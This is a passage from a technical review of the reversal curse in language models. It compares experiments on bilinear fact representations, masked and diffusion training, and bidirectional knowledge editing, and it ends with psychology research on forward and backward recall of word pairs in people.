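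The first term moves a in the direction that reduces its own loss. The second moves a in the direction that reduces b's loss, in proportion to the overlap between α and β. With α = (1, 0, 1) and β = (0, 1, 1), the two terms have weights of 2 and 1. Learning about one Smith therefore disturbs what the model has learned about another, much as an edit to one key affects similar keys. When 20 entities shared each token instead of 10, the scores of some deeper models dropped almost to zero.

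A special memory layer that gives every name almost its own vector raised the scores considerably, while making the model wider helped only a little. The memory layer didn't help an ordinary transformer, so separating the entities isn't enough if the model still has two unconnected representations of each one.

A model with the JEPA design and the memory layer could also store a deduction. After learning that X equals 5, Y equals 3 and X plus Y equals Z, it had to answer that Z equals 8. Z is the answer in the third statement and the subject of the question, so the model again needs one representation for both roles. The model reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.718, while ordinary transformers failed.

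Wang and Sun supplied much of this structure themselves. They decided in advance which layer should represent an entity, and their memory layer relies on every name belonging to exactly one entity. They acknowledge both points and add that the memory layer would interfere if one entity had several names. The JEPA design also replaces next-token prediction, so it shows how to build a model that reverses facts but is weaker evidence of what existing models could learn.

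### Families with missing parents

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, used an ordinary transformer with next-token training. They invented 1,000 families of ten people, with eight relations: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. The training text contained all 36 facts about each of 500 families. For the other 500, it left out the 12 facts about who each person's father and mother were. For example, it included the fact that Cody Scott Wall's son is Julian Scott Wall, but not that Julian's father is Cody. The researchers then asked the model to name these fathers and mothers.

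The researchers trained 27 models with 206 million parameters each, using nine levels of weight decay from 0 to 6 and three random seeds per level. Every model learned the training text perfectly. With weight decay below 1, all did badly on the missing parents. At higher levels, some models got nearly everything right while others still failed, and models at the same level differed only in random seed.

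A model that fails this test can still score well above zero, because each family has only three fathers. A model that identifies the family but guesses the person would be right a third of the time. The failed model that the researchers examined most closely scored below 40%.

To find out what the successful models had learned, Kim and colleagues tested whether a matrix for each relation could pick out the right pairs of people. They took the hidden states s and o at the end of two names and computed

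score = sᵀMo

where M is a matrix for one relation, such as "husband". They fitted it on 125 families and tested it on 125 others. This structure is called bilinear because the score is linear in each of the two vectors. In the successful model, it identified the right person more than 95% of the time in the best of the middle layers (6 to 9 of 12). In the failed one, accuracy stayed low throughout and often near one third. Two simpler structures, which turn the subject's vector into the object's by a linear map or by adding a fixed vector, did poorly in both.

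A bilinear structure would make reversal easy. Since sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs, the transpose of a relation's matrix scores the inverse relation if each person has the same vector as subject and as object. Multiplying two matrices chains two relations, so "mother" and "husband" together give "father". Kim and colleagues found that both operations worked in the successful model.

The transpose test adds little evidence, though. The researchers fitted each matrix to a table showing which people stand in the relation, using the same vectors for subjects and objects. The table for "wife" is the table for "husband" with rows and columns swapped, so the fitting formula makes one matrix the transpose of the other, apart from differences in tuning. The test also covered only spouses and siblings, not the parent relations missing from the training text. The product test is better evidence because the fitting procedure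 doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

### Edits that reach the reverse fact

Kim and colleagues then made 50 edits to each model, one at a time. Each edit fine-tuned the second MLP matrix of a single layer on one sentence, to give a woman a new husband from the same family. They tested whether the edited model identified the woman as the new husband's wife, him as her children's father, and the children as his son and daughter.

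Both kinds of model learned the edited fact almost perfectly. The models that could answer reversed questions also updated most of the related facts, and the others updated almost none. Across models, the bilinear probe's best accuracy accounted for about 94% of the variation in how well edits spread (R² = 0.939). Since the models tend to either succeed or fail, much of this correlation could come from the difference between the two groups.

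The editor was as crude as the ones that fail on BAKE, the benchmark of reversed edits, so whether an edit also changes the reverse fact can depend on the model as well as the editor. Editing worked best in layers 1 to 4, below those where the bilinear structure was clearest. This fits the idea that an edit has to come early enough for later layers to use it.

Some of the expected answers are questionable, because in real life a woman's new husband does not become the father of her existing children. The rule holds in this small world only because every father in it is the mother's husband. The question about the new husband's wife doesn't have this problem. Kim and colleagues also say they have not checked whether large pretrained models contain such structures, and they think it unlikely that one structure would hold all of a model's knowledge.

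### A model that knows the rule and still fails

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) provides the contrary evidence. It introduced the test that Coda-Forno and colleagues later used, which has 20,000 facts about invented entities, all but 200 of them also stated in reverse. The paper's next-token model failed on the 200 missing reversals too, although it recalled those facts in the trained direction and could reverse a fact that was in its prompt.

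The term "latent learning" comes from experiments on rats in mazes. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed, but when the experimenters later put them back hungry or thirsty, they ran straight to the right place. They had learned where the food and water were before they had any use for that information. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues argue that training a network's weights usually doesn't produce this kind of learning, because it stores information in the form used for the current task.

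They found the same pattern in a task that doesn't involve reversal. A model learned thousands of codebooks, each of which translates 40 symbols into others. It could recite a codebook from memory, and it could encode a message when the codebook was in its prompt. But without the codebook in its prompt, it could not encode symbols that it had seen only in that codebook's definition and never in an encoded message.

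Putting the original training example back into the prompt solved both problems. The researchers used oracle retrieval, which always includes a relevant example among several irrelevant ones, in both training and testing. Irrelevant examples alone didn't help, and neither did a much larger batch of training data. The model also had to learn to use what it retrieved. One in eight of the original training sequences showed a fact and its reverse side by side. When the researchers removed these sequences, the model with retrieval scored only about 12% on the reversed questions.

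An oracle avoids the hard part of retrieval, which is finding the right example. Finding it may be easy for a simple reversed question, because a search for "Aristotle" finds "Plato taught Aristotle" wherever the name appears in the sentence. But while retrieval can help the model answer, it doesn't change the weights, which still store the fact in only one direction.

In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether models can use an inverse relation and whether they can recall names in reverse order. They trained models from scratch on text about invented relatives. If the text said only that A is the father of B, the question "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation but keeps the names in their training order. Under the best conditions, the models answered more than 95% of such questions correctly. Accuracy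 dropped sharply when the question gave B and asked for A.

The models also learned to apply the inverse relation to new people in the prompt, but only with enough data. Accuracy rose abruptly once the training text covered more than about 2,000 groups of relatives. With 10,000 groups, accuracy for father-son and similar pairs was 95% when the text described each group in ten versions and 13.5% when it described each in only one. So a model can correctly infer the father from the son when the prompt gives the relation, yet fail to do so when it learned the relation in training.

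### Why do the family models succeed?

Some of Kim and colleagues' models therefore do what Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues' model could not, even though both teams used next-token training and gave many other facts in both directions. The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Names | Weight decay | Missing reverse facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Sun, no names | One vector per entity | 0.25 | Mean reciprocal rank 0.81–0.98 |
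| Wang and Sun, with names | Two tokens, shared by unrelated entities | 0.25 | 0.0% |
| Kim and colleagues | First name and a family name shared by relatives | 0 to below 1 | Low |
| Kim and colleagues | The same | 1 to 6 | Low or nearly perfect, depending on the seed |
| Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues | Invented entities | No sweep reported | Near 0% |

Weight decay is a form of regularisation, which discourages a model from simply memorising its training text. It clearly matters in the family experiment, where all 27 models saw the same facts, but it isn't enough, since some models failed even at high levels. Strong weight decay might have helped Wang and Sun's two-token models, or the model that failed on the 200 reversed facts, to succeed. The shrinkage per step is the weight decay times the learning rate, so at their peak learning rates, a weight decay of 1 in Kim and colleagues'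 set-up shrinks the weights 12 times as fast as Wang and Sun's setting does.

**Shared family names.** The question about Julian Scott Wall's father contains "Scott Wall", and so does every training sentence about Cody. The model could therefore get from the family name to any of the ten family members in the trained direction. Every family also has the same structure: two older couples each have a son and a daughter, and a third couple, made up of one child from each side, has a son and a daughter too. A model could store, under "Scott Wall", which first name belongs in each of the ten places. It could then find Julian's place and apply a fixed rule, learned from the 500 complete families, for which place holds his father. This would not require a link from Julian to Cody. It could also produce the bilinear structure, since a matrix can record which places in the tree are related in which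 way.

Chaudhry and colleagues designed their test around invented celebrities so that a model could answer only by inverting the trained statement. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues measured how much other routes to the answer help. In a dataset about categories of things, their ordinary model did fairly well on reversed questions when related entities had similar properties, but worse when the wrong options also shared those properties.

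The layout of the text also helps. Each training document contained all the facts about one family, and the researchers shuffled the order of the facts in 1,000 different ways. The model therefore often had to predict "Cody" at the start of a sentence after the text had already mentioned Julian. This comes close to predicting A with B in the input, even though no sentence in that family's document named Cody as a father.

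**Inference through other relations.** Kim and colleagues point out that a model can work out a missing father from two other facts, such as who the mother's husband is and who his son is. But the second fact runs from parent to child. In the incomplete families, the facts about a child lead only to siblings, a spouse and the child's own children, so no chain of forward steps leads to a parent. The other relations can help place each person in the tree, but the model still has to reverse a fact to name a parent.

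**Data size** is the weakest explanation. The families provide 30,000 distinct facts, fewer than the 39,800 statements in the experiment that failed. They give more two-way examples per relation, about 3,000 for "father" compared with 990, but the model that failed could already reverse facts in its prompt, so it had learned the rule and did not need more examples.

Shared names and whole-family documents seem the most likely reasons that models can solve the family task, with weight decay affecting whether a model finds the solution. No one has tested this directly. An experiment could retrain Kim and colleagues' 27 models on four versions of the same family data, combining either shared family names or unrelated names with either one document per family or one document per fact. If models trained with strong weight decay could still name the missing parents when names were unrelated and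 each fact had its own document, regularisation would be enough to make next-token training store reversible facts. If accuracy fell to near zero, the original successful models probably looked up a family tree under the family's name rather than reversing individual facts. Repeating the 50 edits in each version would show whether edits spread to reverse facts for the same reason.

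## Does training in both directions give one stored fact or two?

When Kim and colleagues edited their successful family models to give a woman a new husband, the models usually also named her as his wife. A single stored fact that works in both directions would produce this result. Most other models that answer in reverse learned to do so through masked training. For "Paris is the capital of France", this training sometimes hides "France" and sometimes "Paris", so a model can learn both answers without connecting them. It would then hold two entries, one from Paris to France and one from France to Paris, and editing one would not change the other.

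### Reversal after masked training

Lv and colleagues taught GLM to reverse new facts by training it to fill in blanks, then adapted Llama models to the same kind of training. Their method, BICO, lets each token attend to the words on both sides during fine-tuning, and the model returns to its usual causal mask when it generates text. Accuracy on reversed questions about Berglund and colleagues' invented people rose from zero to about 70%.

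*Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs* (Pan, Hahami and colleagues, 2025) keeps the causal mask during training as well. Its method puts a partly hidden copy of each document before the full text, with different tokens hidden on each pass. Coda-Forno and colleagues later used this method on Gemma-3.

For comparison, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. LLaDA's training draws a new masking rate t for each text, as Kitouni and colleagues' method does, and computes

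loss = −(1/t) × sum over hidden tokens of log P(token | partly hidden text)

To answer a question, LLaDA starts from an answer made up entirely of masks and fills them in over several steps.

The table gives results for the invented people whose names came first in training, and for 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025. Each score is the share of the right answer's words that appear in the model's answer, measured at the best point in training.

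| Model and fine-tuning | People, trained order | People, reverse | Articles, trained order | Articles, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, next-token | 37.4% | 0.0% | 37.7% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1, next-token, with rewordings in the same order | 91.0% | 0.4% | 68.5% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.1, masked copy first | 65.8% | 94.9% | 98.0% | 93.0% |
| LLaDA | 87.3% | 91.3% | 90.8% | 77.8% |

Adding rewordings to ordinary fine-tuning improved answers to questions asked in the trained order but did almost nothing for reversed questions about the people. On the articles, rewordings that also changed the order of the information raised Llama's score on reversed questions to 62.8%, still well below the 93.0% it reached with masked copies of the original text.

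Masked training also improved answers in the trained order. When fine-tuned on 100 invented biographies, each worded only one way, Llama scored 12.1% on questions about a named person with ordinary training and 97.1% with masked training. Masking sometimes hides details, such as the birth date, that come before an attribute, so the model has to learn to predict the attribute from the name alone, as Allen-Zhu and Li's models did from varied biographies. A program can therefore supply some of the forms missing from the training text without writing new sentences.

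Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?*, found a related advantage on a larger scale. They continued training existing models on 12,290 facts from Wikipedia's "Did You Know" column, then tested them with WikiDYK, a benchmark of 77,180 questions about those facts. Models with a causal mask had 23% lower reliability, a measure of whether a model has memorised a fact, than bidirectional models. Bidirectional attention therefore seems to help models learn facts as well as reverse them. Available bidirectional models are much smaller than current autoregressive ones, so Zhang and colleagues propose using groups of them as a memory that a larger model can query.

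### Masked models that still fail

In LLaDA's best-known reversal test, Shen Nie and colleagues, who built the model, gave models one line of a Chinese poem and asked for the next or the previous one, using 496 pairs of lines. GPT-4o got 82.7% of the next lines right and 34.3% of the previous ones, while LLaDA got 51.8% and 45.6%. LLaDA's gap was smaller partly because it did worse on next lines, but it also did better than GPT-4o on previous lines.

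The gap is larger when LLaDA learns new facts in one order. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* reports fine-tuning three models on parent-child pairs stated in one direction and testing them in the other. The models were LLaDA, Dream (a masked diffusion model with 7 billion parameters that began as an autoregressive one) and Qwen-3.5 (a recent autoregressive model with 4 billion parameters).

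| Model | Parent to child: trained | Parent to child: reverse | Child to parent: trained | Child to parent: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 76.7% | 48.3% | 87.7% | 43.7% |
| Dream | 62.0% | 50.0% | 83.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen-3.5 | 99.0% | 3.0% | 100.0% | 1.0% |

The masked diffusion models reversed many more facts than Qwen-3.5 did, but they still scored 12 to 44 points lower when the question was in the other direction.

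He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, found an even larger gap and a problem with wording. They trained LLaDA on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", then taught it to answer questions of the form "A's parent is whom?" It scored as follows on four ways of asking about the same facts:

| Question | Expected answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | B | 92.0% |
| Whose child is A? | B | 24.5% |
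| Who is B's child? | A | 46.7% |
| Whose parent is B? | A | 24.9% |

LLaDA did worse on "Whose child is A?" than on the reversed question "Who is B's child?", even though the first question gives A and has B as its answer, as the training questions did. The direction of the question therefore can't explain all of these errors.

The second stage of LLaDA's training may have caused some of the reversal failures. Earlier training could hide either name, but the second stage always showed the question and hid the answer. Although LLaDA is bidirectional, this stage trained it only to predict B from A.

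He, Wei and colleagues name three causes of the failure: the model treats parts of a name as separate items, the data mostly run in one direction, and the training text doesn't connect a relation such as "parent" to its inverse, "child". They found broken or mixed-up names in 27% of the errors, which supports the first cause. Their method, DiffER, hides whole names at once and adds 200 pairs stated in both directions and 200 exercises on inverse relations. After training on the same question form, it raised accuracy on the three difficult questions by only 1.4 to 3.6 points. These causes may be real, but addressing them this way left most of the failure in place.

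### What the two word orders share

What a one-layer masked model learns about filling a gap to the left of B also helps it fill a gap to the right. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* explains how. A visible token B adds

α × Y[A, B]

to the score of A in the gap. Y[A, B] is an effective weight that measures how much seeing B favours A as the answer, much like an entry in the matrix for Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan. The number α is the share of attention that the gap gives to B. In many current models, position affects α but not Y, so the same Y[A, B] helps whether B is on the left or the right.

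Suppose training hides A, the model gives A a probability of 0.1, and α is 0.6. A training step of size η raises Y[A, B] by

0.6 × (1 − 0.1) × η = 0.54η

If B gets an attention share of 0.3 in the reverse question and the attention doesn't change, A's score there rises by 0.3 × 0.54η, or about 0.16η. The model improves at the reverse question without training on any example in which B comes first.

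The study tested this by training one-layer models on pairs of letters in which the lower-case letter always came before its capital, with filler tokens in the other positions. The models had to recover the lower-case letter from the capital in both orders. Only the way of encoding position varied. These are the results for sequences of ten tokens:

| How the model encodes position | Trained order | Reversed order |
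|---|---|---|
| Adds a learned position vector to each token | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| Rotates the vectors that attention compares (RoPE) | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| Adjusts attention by distance (ALiBi) | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Adding a position vector to each token makes B's contribution depend on where B is, so the model can't fully reuse what it learned. The other two methods keep position information out of Y. A next-token model learned the trained order almost perfectly but scored 0% on the reverse order.

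These results show that a model can share information between two word orders, but in both orders it predicts A from B. Answering the ordinary question means predicting B from A, which uses a different entry, Y[B, A]. Masked training raises Y[A, B] when A is hidden and Y[B, A] when B is hidden. In this one-layer model, a fact that works in both directions therefore needs two entries. The letter experiment also has no relation words, so it doesn't show how a model learns that "parent" is the inverse of "child".

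### Looking for a shared fact inside the network

Coda-Forno and colleagues studied whether larger trained networks also use two entries. They compared next-token training, training BERT-style models to fill in hidden words, and next-token training with a masked copy in the prompt. They used four sets of facts: the made-up entities, the invented people, Lampinen and colleagues' categories with invented names, and nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".

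On the made-up entities, where next-token training had failed, the BERT-style model correctly answered 100% of the reversed questions and the model with masked copies 99.5%. On the nonsense comparisons, they scored 60.2% and 16.7%. When training never hid the first item, A, all four scores dropped to 0%, as had the scores for the invented people. The team did not apply this test to the categories, where it isn't well defined.

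In a separate experiment on the opposite case, the researchers trained a BERT-style model on "A > B", where ">" stands for the relation, sometimes hiding A or the relation but never B. When prompted to complete "A >", the model never produced B, so learning to predict A from B had not taught it the reverse.

For the reverse question, the models stored the relation and not just an association between A and B. After learning that femp are more dangerous than glon, they never wrongly answered "femp" when asked what glon are more dangerous than.

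To see how models represent the two directions, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded the activations between the two MLP matrices at the point where a model gives its answer. For each of 20 facts, they measured the cosine distance from its activations to those of its reverse and those of other facts. This distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. In both kinds of masked training, a fact's activations stayed far from those of its reverse. In the BERT-style model, the reverse was about as far away as an unrelated fact.

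A fixed step, like the one from "man" to "king" in word vectors, could still connect two distant representations. In that case, the vector

fact − its reverse

should look different from the vector

fact − another fact

The researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell these differences apart. For models trained with masked copies, it couldn't distinguish a reversed fact from an unrelated one. For BERT-style models, it mainly confused reversed facts with other facts about the same A. They conclude that masked training stores a second entry for the reverse direction.

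How each model organises its entries is less clear. In the distance measurements, the model with masked copies groups facts about the same entity more strongly, but the paper concludes the opposite based on the linear classifier.

The measurements also don't rule out a single fact stored in shared weights. A model could use one matrix M to get from Paris to France and its transpose to get back, as in the bilinear structure that Kim and colleagues found. Both directions would then depend on the same M. Their activations would still differ, because one has to produce "France" and the other "Paris", and no fixed step would connect them. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can detect only linear structure. The largest model they trained had 4 billion parameters.

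The experiments that never hid one of the items are better evidence that the model stores two entries. If both directions used the same M, training one should have improved the other at least a little, but accuracy in the untrained direction stayed at zero.

### How a masked diffusion model looks up a fact

To test this on larger models, Guo and colleagues edited a fact in one direction and asked about it in the other. They adapted causal tracing to LLaDA to choose where to edit. They hid both the subject and the object of a fact, then restored internal states from a run in which only the object was hidden. A score of 1 means the restored states bring back the full probability of the right answer.

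Restoring the first layer's attention output and the next eight MLPs at the subject's tokens gave a score of 0.94. Restoring the attention output alone gave 0.24, and restoring the MLPs alone gave 0.78. When the researchers let the subject's tokens attend only to the words of the relation in the first layer, the attention output kept 84% of its effect, compared with 21% when the tokens could attend only to one another.

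LLaDA mixes the wording of the relation into its representation of the subject before the early MLPs look up the fact. "Paris" therefore produces different keys in "Paris is the capital of" and "Paris is the political center of", whereas in an autoregressive model it would produce the same key in both. When the subject is hidden and the object is visible, the lookup starts from the object, so "England" produces the key that leads to its capital. Dream showed the same general pattern in the usual direction, from subject to object.

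When an edit is fitted to one sentence, the share of the change that reaches another question depends on that question's key, as with ROME. In LLaDA, reworded questions received about 61% of the change on average, but reversed questions received only 8%.

### Editing both directions from one sentence

Multi-View Edit, the editor that Guo and colleagues propose, starts from one statement and hides different parts of it. For "Paris is the capital of England", it works as follows:

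1. It hides "England" and looks for a value that makes the model fill it in. In some versions, it also hides 40% or 70% of the relation's words or adds text before or after the sentence.
2. It hides "Paris" instead and looks for a separate value that makes the model fill in "Paris" from "England". Again, it hides part of the relation.
3. For each direction, it averages the keys across these versions and writes the average key and its value into an early MLP, using ROME's formula.

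All the versions in one direction share a value, so that value has to work for each version. The user doesn't need to write a reversed sentence or any rewordings, but the program needs the subject, relation and object to be identified.

The table gives results on BAKE, the benchmark of reversed edits. The single-wording edits leave the relation fully visible.

| Edit | LLaDA, paraphrase | LLaDA, reverse | Dream, paraphrase | Dream, reverse |
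|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.4% | – | 20.3% |
| Forward only, single wording | 73.0% | 22.5% | 88.4% | 20.1% |
| Both directions, single wording | 65.5% | 42.0% | 87.5% | 73.0% |
| Multi-View Edit | 84.6% | 63.2% | 96.3% | 83.6% |

The second row is the most direct evidence on whether the model stores one fact or two. Both models learned from masked text and can use either entity to look up the other. Yet after an edit that made Paris the capital of England, they were no more likely to name Paris as England's capital. Reverse accuracy improved only when the editor added a second entry.

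Guo and colleagues also prove that one ROME-style edit can improve at most one direction. But the proof assumes that no single value works for both directions, which is close to its conclusion, so the measured scores are better evidence.

Earlier editors of autoregressive models (ROME, MEMIT and BIRD) gained less than three points on BAKE's open reverse questions when tested on GPT-J and LLaMA-2. The comparison isn't controlled, because the models and the sets of edits differ, and ROME and MEMIT received only the forward fact. A fairer test would give ROME a second edit for the reversed statement.

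The scores in the table also use BAKE's original pass rule, which is lenient enough that unedited models can score above 20%. When Dream had to write its own answers to QAEdit's reworded questions, it got 20.2% fully right after Multi-View Edit and 16.5% after the single-wording edit. For LLaDA, the figures were 12.6% and 11.7%. The researchers did not test reversed questions this way, but the share that the edited models would answer correctly in their own words is probably well below 63% and 84%.

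Hiding parts of the relation seems to have helped mainly by making the value the edit delivered work better on reworded questions, rather than by making the edit respond to more keys, as intended. The share of the edit that reached reworded questions hardly changed, from 61% to 62%, but the edit's effect on the new answer's log-probability relative to the old one's rose from 1.5 to 3.3. Adding the second entry, by contrast, raised the share that reached reversed questions from 8% to 56%.

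Two entries are enough to answer both questions correctly, but they make it harder to keep knowledge consistent because every later correction has to change both.

### What would show a single shared fact

A model that learned a new fact in one direction and could then use it in the other would be stronger evidence that training stores one fact. The training should hide only B in the new facts, but both A and B in many others, to give the model practice with reversal. A high score in the untrained direction would then be hard to explain with two independent entries, provided that the names and surrounding text gave no clues. Kim and colleagues' family models came closest, but shared family names may have given such clues.

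Another test is to edit the fact. If both directions use one stored fact, editing it in one direction alone should also make the new reverse answer more probable and the old one less so. Editing one MLP layer in LLaDA and Dream did not have this effect, but changing other parts of the network might still alter a shared fact. Researchers could therefore also remove the weights that a model needs to recall B from A and see whether it can still recall A from B. They would have to check other facts about A and B too, because damage to the model's knowledge of either name would affect both directions even if it stored them separately.

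A less invasive test would compare how different training tasks would change the model's weights. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* found that training LLaDA to fill the gaps in "…'s child is Bob" and "Bob's parent is …" would change its weights in similar ways, but both tasks involve predicting Alice from Bob. It would be more informative to compare predicting Alice from Bob with predicting Bob from Alice. If the model stores one fact, the weight changes for these two tasks should be more similar than those for two different facts about the same people.

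Researchers could also check whether a model fails to recall the same facts in both directions, a test psychologists use with word pairs in human memory. A strong match would be consistent with a single stored fact, but researchers would first have to account for names that are hard to recall in any question.

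## How people recall a learned pair backwards

The test of whether a learner fails on the same items in both directions comes from experiments on word pairs. A participant studies a pair such as ABSENCE–HOLLOW, and the experimenter later gives the first word and asks for the second (forward recall) or gives the second and asks for the first (backward recall). People can usually do both, whereas a language model trained on a fact in one order usually can't recall it in the other. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people use one link for both directions or a separate link for each.

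### One link or two

In 1962 Asch and Ebenholtz proposed the hypothesis of associative symmetry, which holds that a learned pair becomes a single whole and that either word can bring back the other. The rival hypothesis, which goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus in 1885, is that people form one link from A to B and a separate link from B to A. In the strong version that Wolford proposed in 1971, the two links have independent strengths, so whether a person recalls a pair in one direction doesn't help predict whether they recall it in the other.

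Kahana (2002), in *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, expressed both hypotheses as models of memory. Each word is a vector, and memory is a matrix. Studying a pair with vectors a and b adds

γ_f baᵀ + γ_b abᵀ

to the matrix. The first term lets a bring back b, and the second lets b bring back a. The strengths γ_f and γ_b vary from pair to pair. If they vary independently, the model has two independent links, and if they are always equal, it behaves as if it had one. Without the second term, it can recall only forwards. A ROME edit has the same one-way form.

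Another rule stores the pair as a whole by adding

(a + b)(a + b)ᵀ

If a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), every entry of this matrix is 1, and either cue brings back (1, 1), which is a + b. This rule can't strengthen one direction without the other.

For decades, experimenters tried to decide between the hypotheses by comparing average recall in the two directions. Kahana's review of this work found that the averages were nearly always the same when both words came from the same pool of common words. Asch and Ebenholtz had taken such results as support for a single link, but two independent links of equal average strength would produce the same results.

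Suppose a person studies 100 pairs and can recall 50 of them forwards and 50 backwards. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| How memory holds the pairs | Both directions | Forward only | Backward only | Neither | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link per pair | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 |
| Two independent links | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Two links, uneven attention | 34 | 16 | 16 | 34 | 0.64 |

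The last column is Yule's Q, a measure of correlation for yes/no outcomes:

Q = (both × neither − forward only × backward only) / (both × neither + forward only × backward only)

Average recall is 50% in each direction in every row, but Q differs between the first two. In the third row, the person pays attention to only half of the pairs. Each link has an 80% chance of working for those pairs and a 20% chance for the others. The links are still separate, but attention strengthens or weakens both at once, which raises Q to 0.64.

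A high Q alone therefore doesn't show that there is only one link. To address this, Kahana also tested some pairs twice in the same direction. Uneven attention should raise Q for these pairs too, so if the links are separate, Q should be lower when the direction changes than when it stays the same.

### Testing each pair twice

Fifteen students each studied six lists of 12 noun pairs. Each pair appeared on a screen one, three or five times, for two seconds each time, and the students read it aloud from left to right. After each list, they matched visual patterns until they got 30 in a row right, so that no pair was still fresh in mind. They then took a test on every pair, matched more patterns and took a second test on every pair. Half of the pairs were tested in the opposite direction the second time.

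On the first test, the students recalled 56.9% of the pairs forwards and 56.5% backwards. The average Q was 0.88 for pairs tested twice in the same direction and 0.91 for pairs tested in both directions. Changing direction therefore made no difference to how well the first result predicted the second. Kahana concluded that the links are either symmetric or very highly correlated.

The students did better on the second test when it had the same direction as the first, which doesn't fit a single link so well. Recalling a word seems to have strengthened the direction they had just used. Aenugu and Huber (2021), in *Asymmetric Weights and Retrieval Practice in an Autoassociative Neural Network Model*, argued that this learning distorts the comparison. If a correct first answer makes the same answer more likely next time, same-direction tests will agree even when the original links were weakly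 related.

The researchers fitted a small neural network to each student's results, with a parameter for the correlation between forward and backward learning. When the network could not learn from the first test, the best-fitting correlation averaged 0.94. When it could, the average was about 0.45, and the fitting error fell from 9.1 to 4.6. The students' response times also suggested separate links for the two directions. After answering correctly on the first test, students were faster on the second only if it tested the pair in the same direction.

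These estimates depend on the network's design and on data from only 15 students, whose individual values ranged from 0 to 1. Aenugu and Huber also couldn't tell whether the asymmetry arose when the students studied the pairs or when they took the first test. The response times are more direct evidence that practice in one direction doesn't fully carry over to the other.

### Pairs with a meaning

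A fact is more like TEACHER–CLASSROOM than ABSENCE–HOLLOW, because its two parts are related in meaning. *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically* (Popov, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of pair. Participants studied 30 related and 30 unrelated pairs, then took alternating forward and backward tests. They saw the correct answer after each response, so they could learn from every test.

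If a pair has one link that is used in both directions, practice in one direction should improve the next test in the other. This happened with the unrelated pairs. In the second experiment, which had 30 participants, accuracy on them rose by 24 percentage points from the first forward test to the first backward test. Accuracy on the related pairs rose by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant, and then by 9 points on the third test, which was forward again. Practice from TEACHER to CLASSROOM had helped recall in that direction but not in reverse.

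Popov and colleagues suggest that people store different relations for the two directions, such as "works in" and "is a workplace for". People may also treat each order as a unit with its own meaning. For example, a forest hunter is a hunter, but a hunter forest is a forest. Human memory would then normally hold two entries per fact, which is also what Coda-Forno and colleagues found in models with masked training.

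But the participants did as well on the first backward test of the related pairs as on the first forward test. Studying a pair in one order had apparently given them a usable link in each direction, even if later practice strengthened the links separately. They may have guessed some of the answers, since a person can guess TEACHER from CLASSROOM without remembering the pair. But guessing can't explain Kahana's results with random nouns, where backward recall was also as good as forward recall.

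Whether people store a pair as one link or two is therefore a separate question from the reversal curse. Under either hypothesis, people who study a pair in one order can usually recall it in both. A language model could also answer both questions if it stored two entries, but next-token training on one order creates only one of them.

### Where backward recall is harder

People do clearly favour the forward direction with ordered lists. Kahana reports that when people recall a list freely, they are about twice as likely to go from one word to the word that followed it in the list as to the word that preceded it. Kahana and Caplan (2002), in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists*, found a forward advantage even in lists of three words. Berglund and colleagues mention, though only as an anecdote, that people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards.

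Practice at producing only one word of a pair can also make recall asymmetric. In the older "anticipation" method, participants repeatedly saw the first word of a pair and had to produce the second. They then recalled the pairs better forwards than backwards. Asch and Ebenholtz argued that the link was symmetric but that the second word had become easier to produce. Later experiments by Horowitz and colleagues supported this, as recall was symmetric when both words of a pair had served equally often as cue and answer.

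The same reasoning predicts an asymmetry in foreign vocabulary. A learner who always sees the Spanish word "casa" and answers "house" only has to recognise "casa". Going from "house" to "casa" should be harder, even if the link between the words is symmetric, because the learner has never practised producing "casa". Difficulty producing the answer can't fully explain the asymmetry in language models, since Chaudhry and colleagues' model could produce all the names.

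A symmetric link can also give unequal recall if one word has more competing associations. Suppose A is already linked to five other words and B to two. In Kahana's model of a pair stored as a whole, cue A retrieves B along with five competitors, while cue B retrieves A along with only two, so backward recall, from B to A, is easier. This may be why concrete nouns are better cues than abstract ones, whichever comes first in the pair. Old facts compete with edited ones in a similar way.

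Two older experiments in Kahana's review are harder to explain with a symmetric link. In 1970, Wollen, Fox and Lowry showed participants word pairs at a rate of one per second and had them read the pairs aloud, which left little time to rehearse. Partway through learning, the group tested forwards remembered more than the group tested backwards. Also in 1970, Waugh had people who already knew a list practise it forwards 15 times. They got faster over the first five or six rounds, but slowed almost to their original speed when the test switched to backward recall. Kahana suggests the first result could still arise from a symmetric link if reading the first word changes how people interpret the second. Waugh thought the memory itself might be symmetric and that practice had trained only the act of recalling it.

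### Word triplets after a night's sleep

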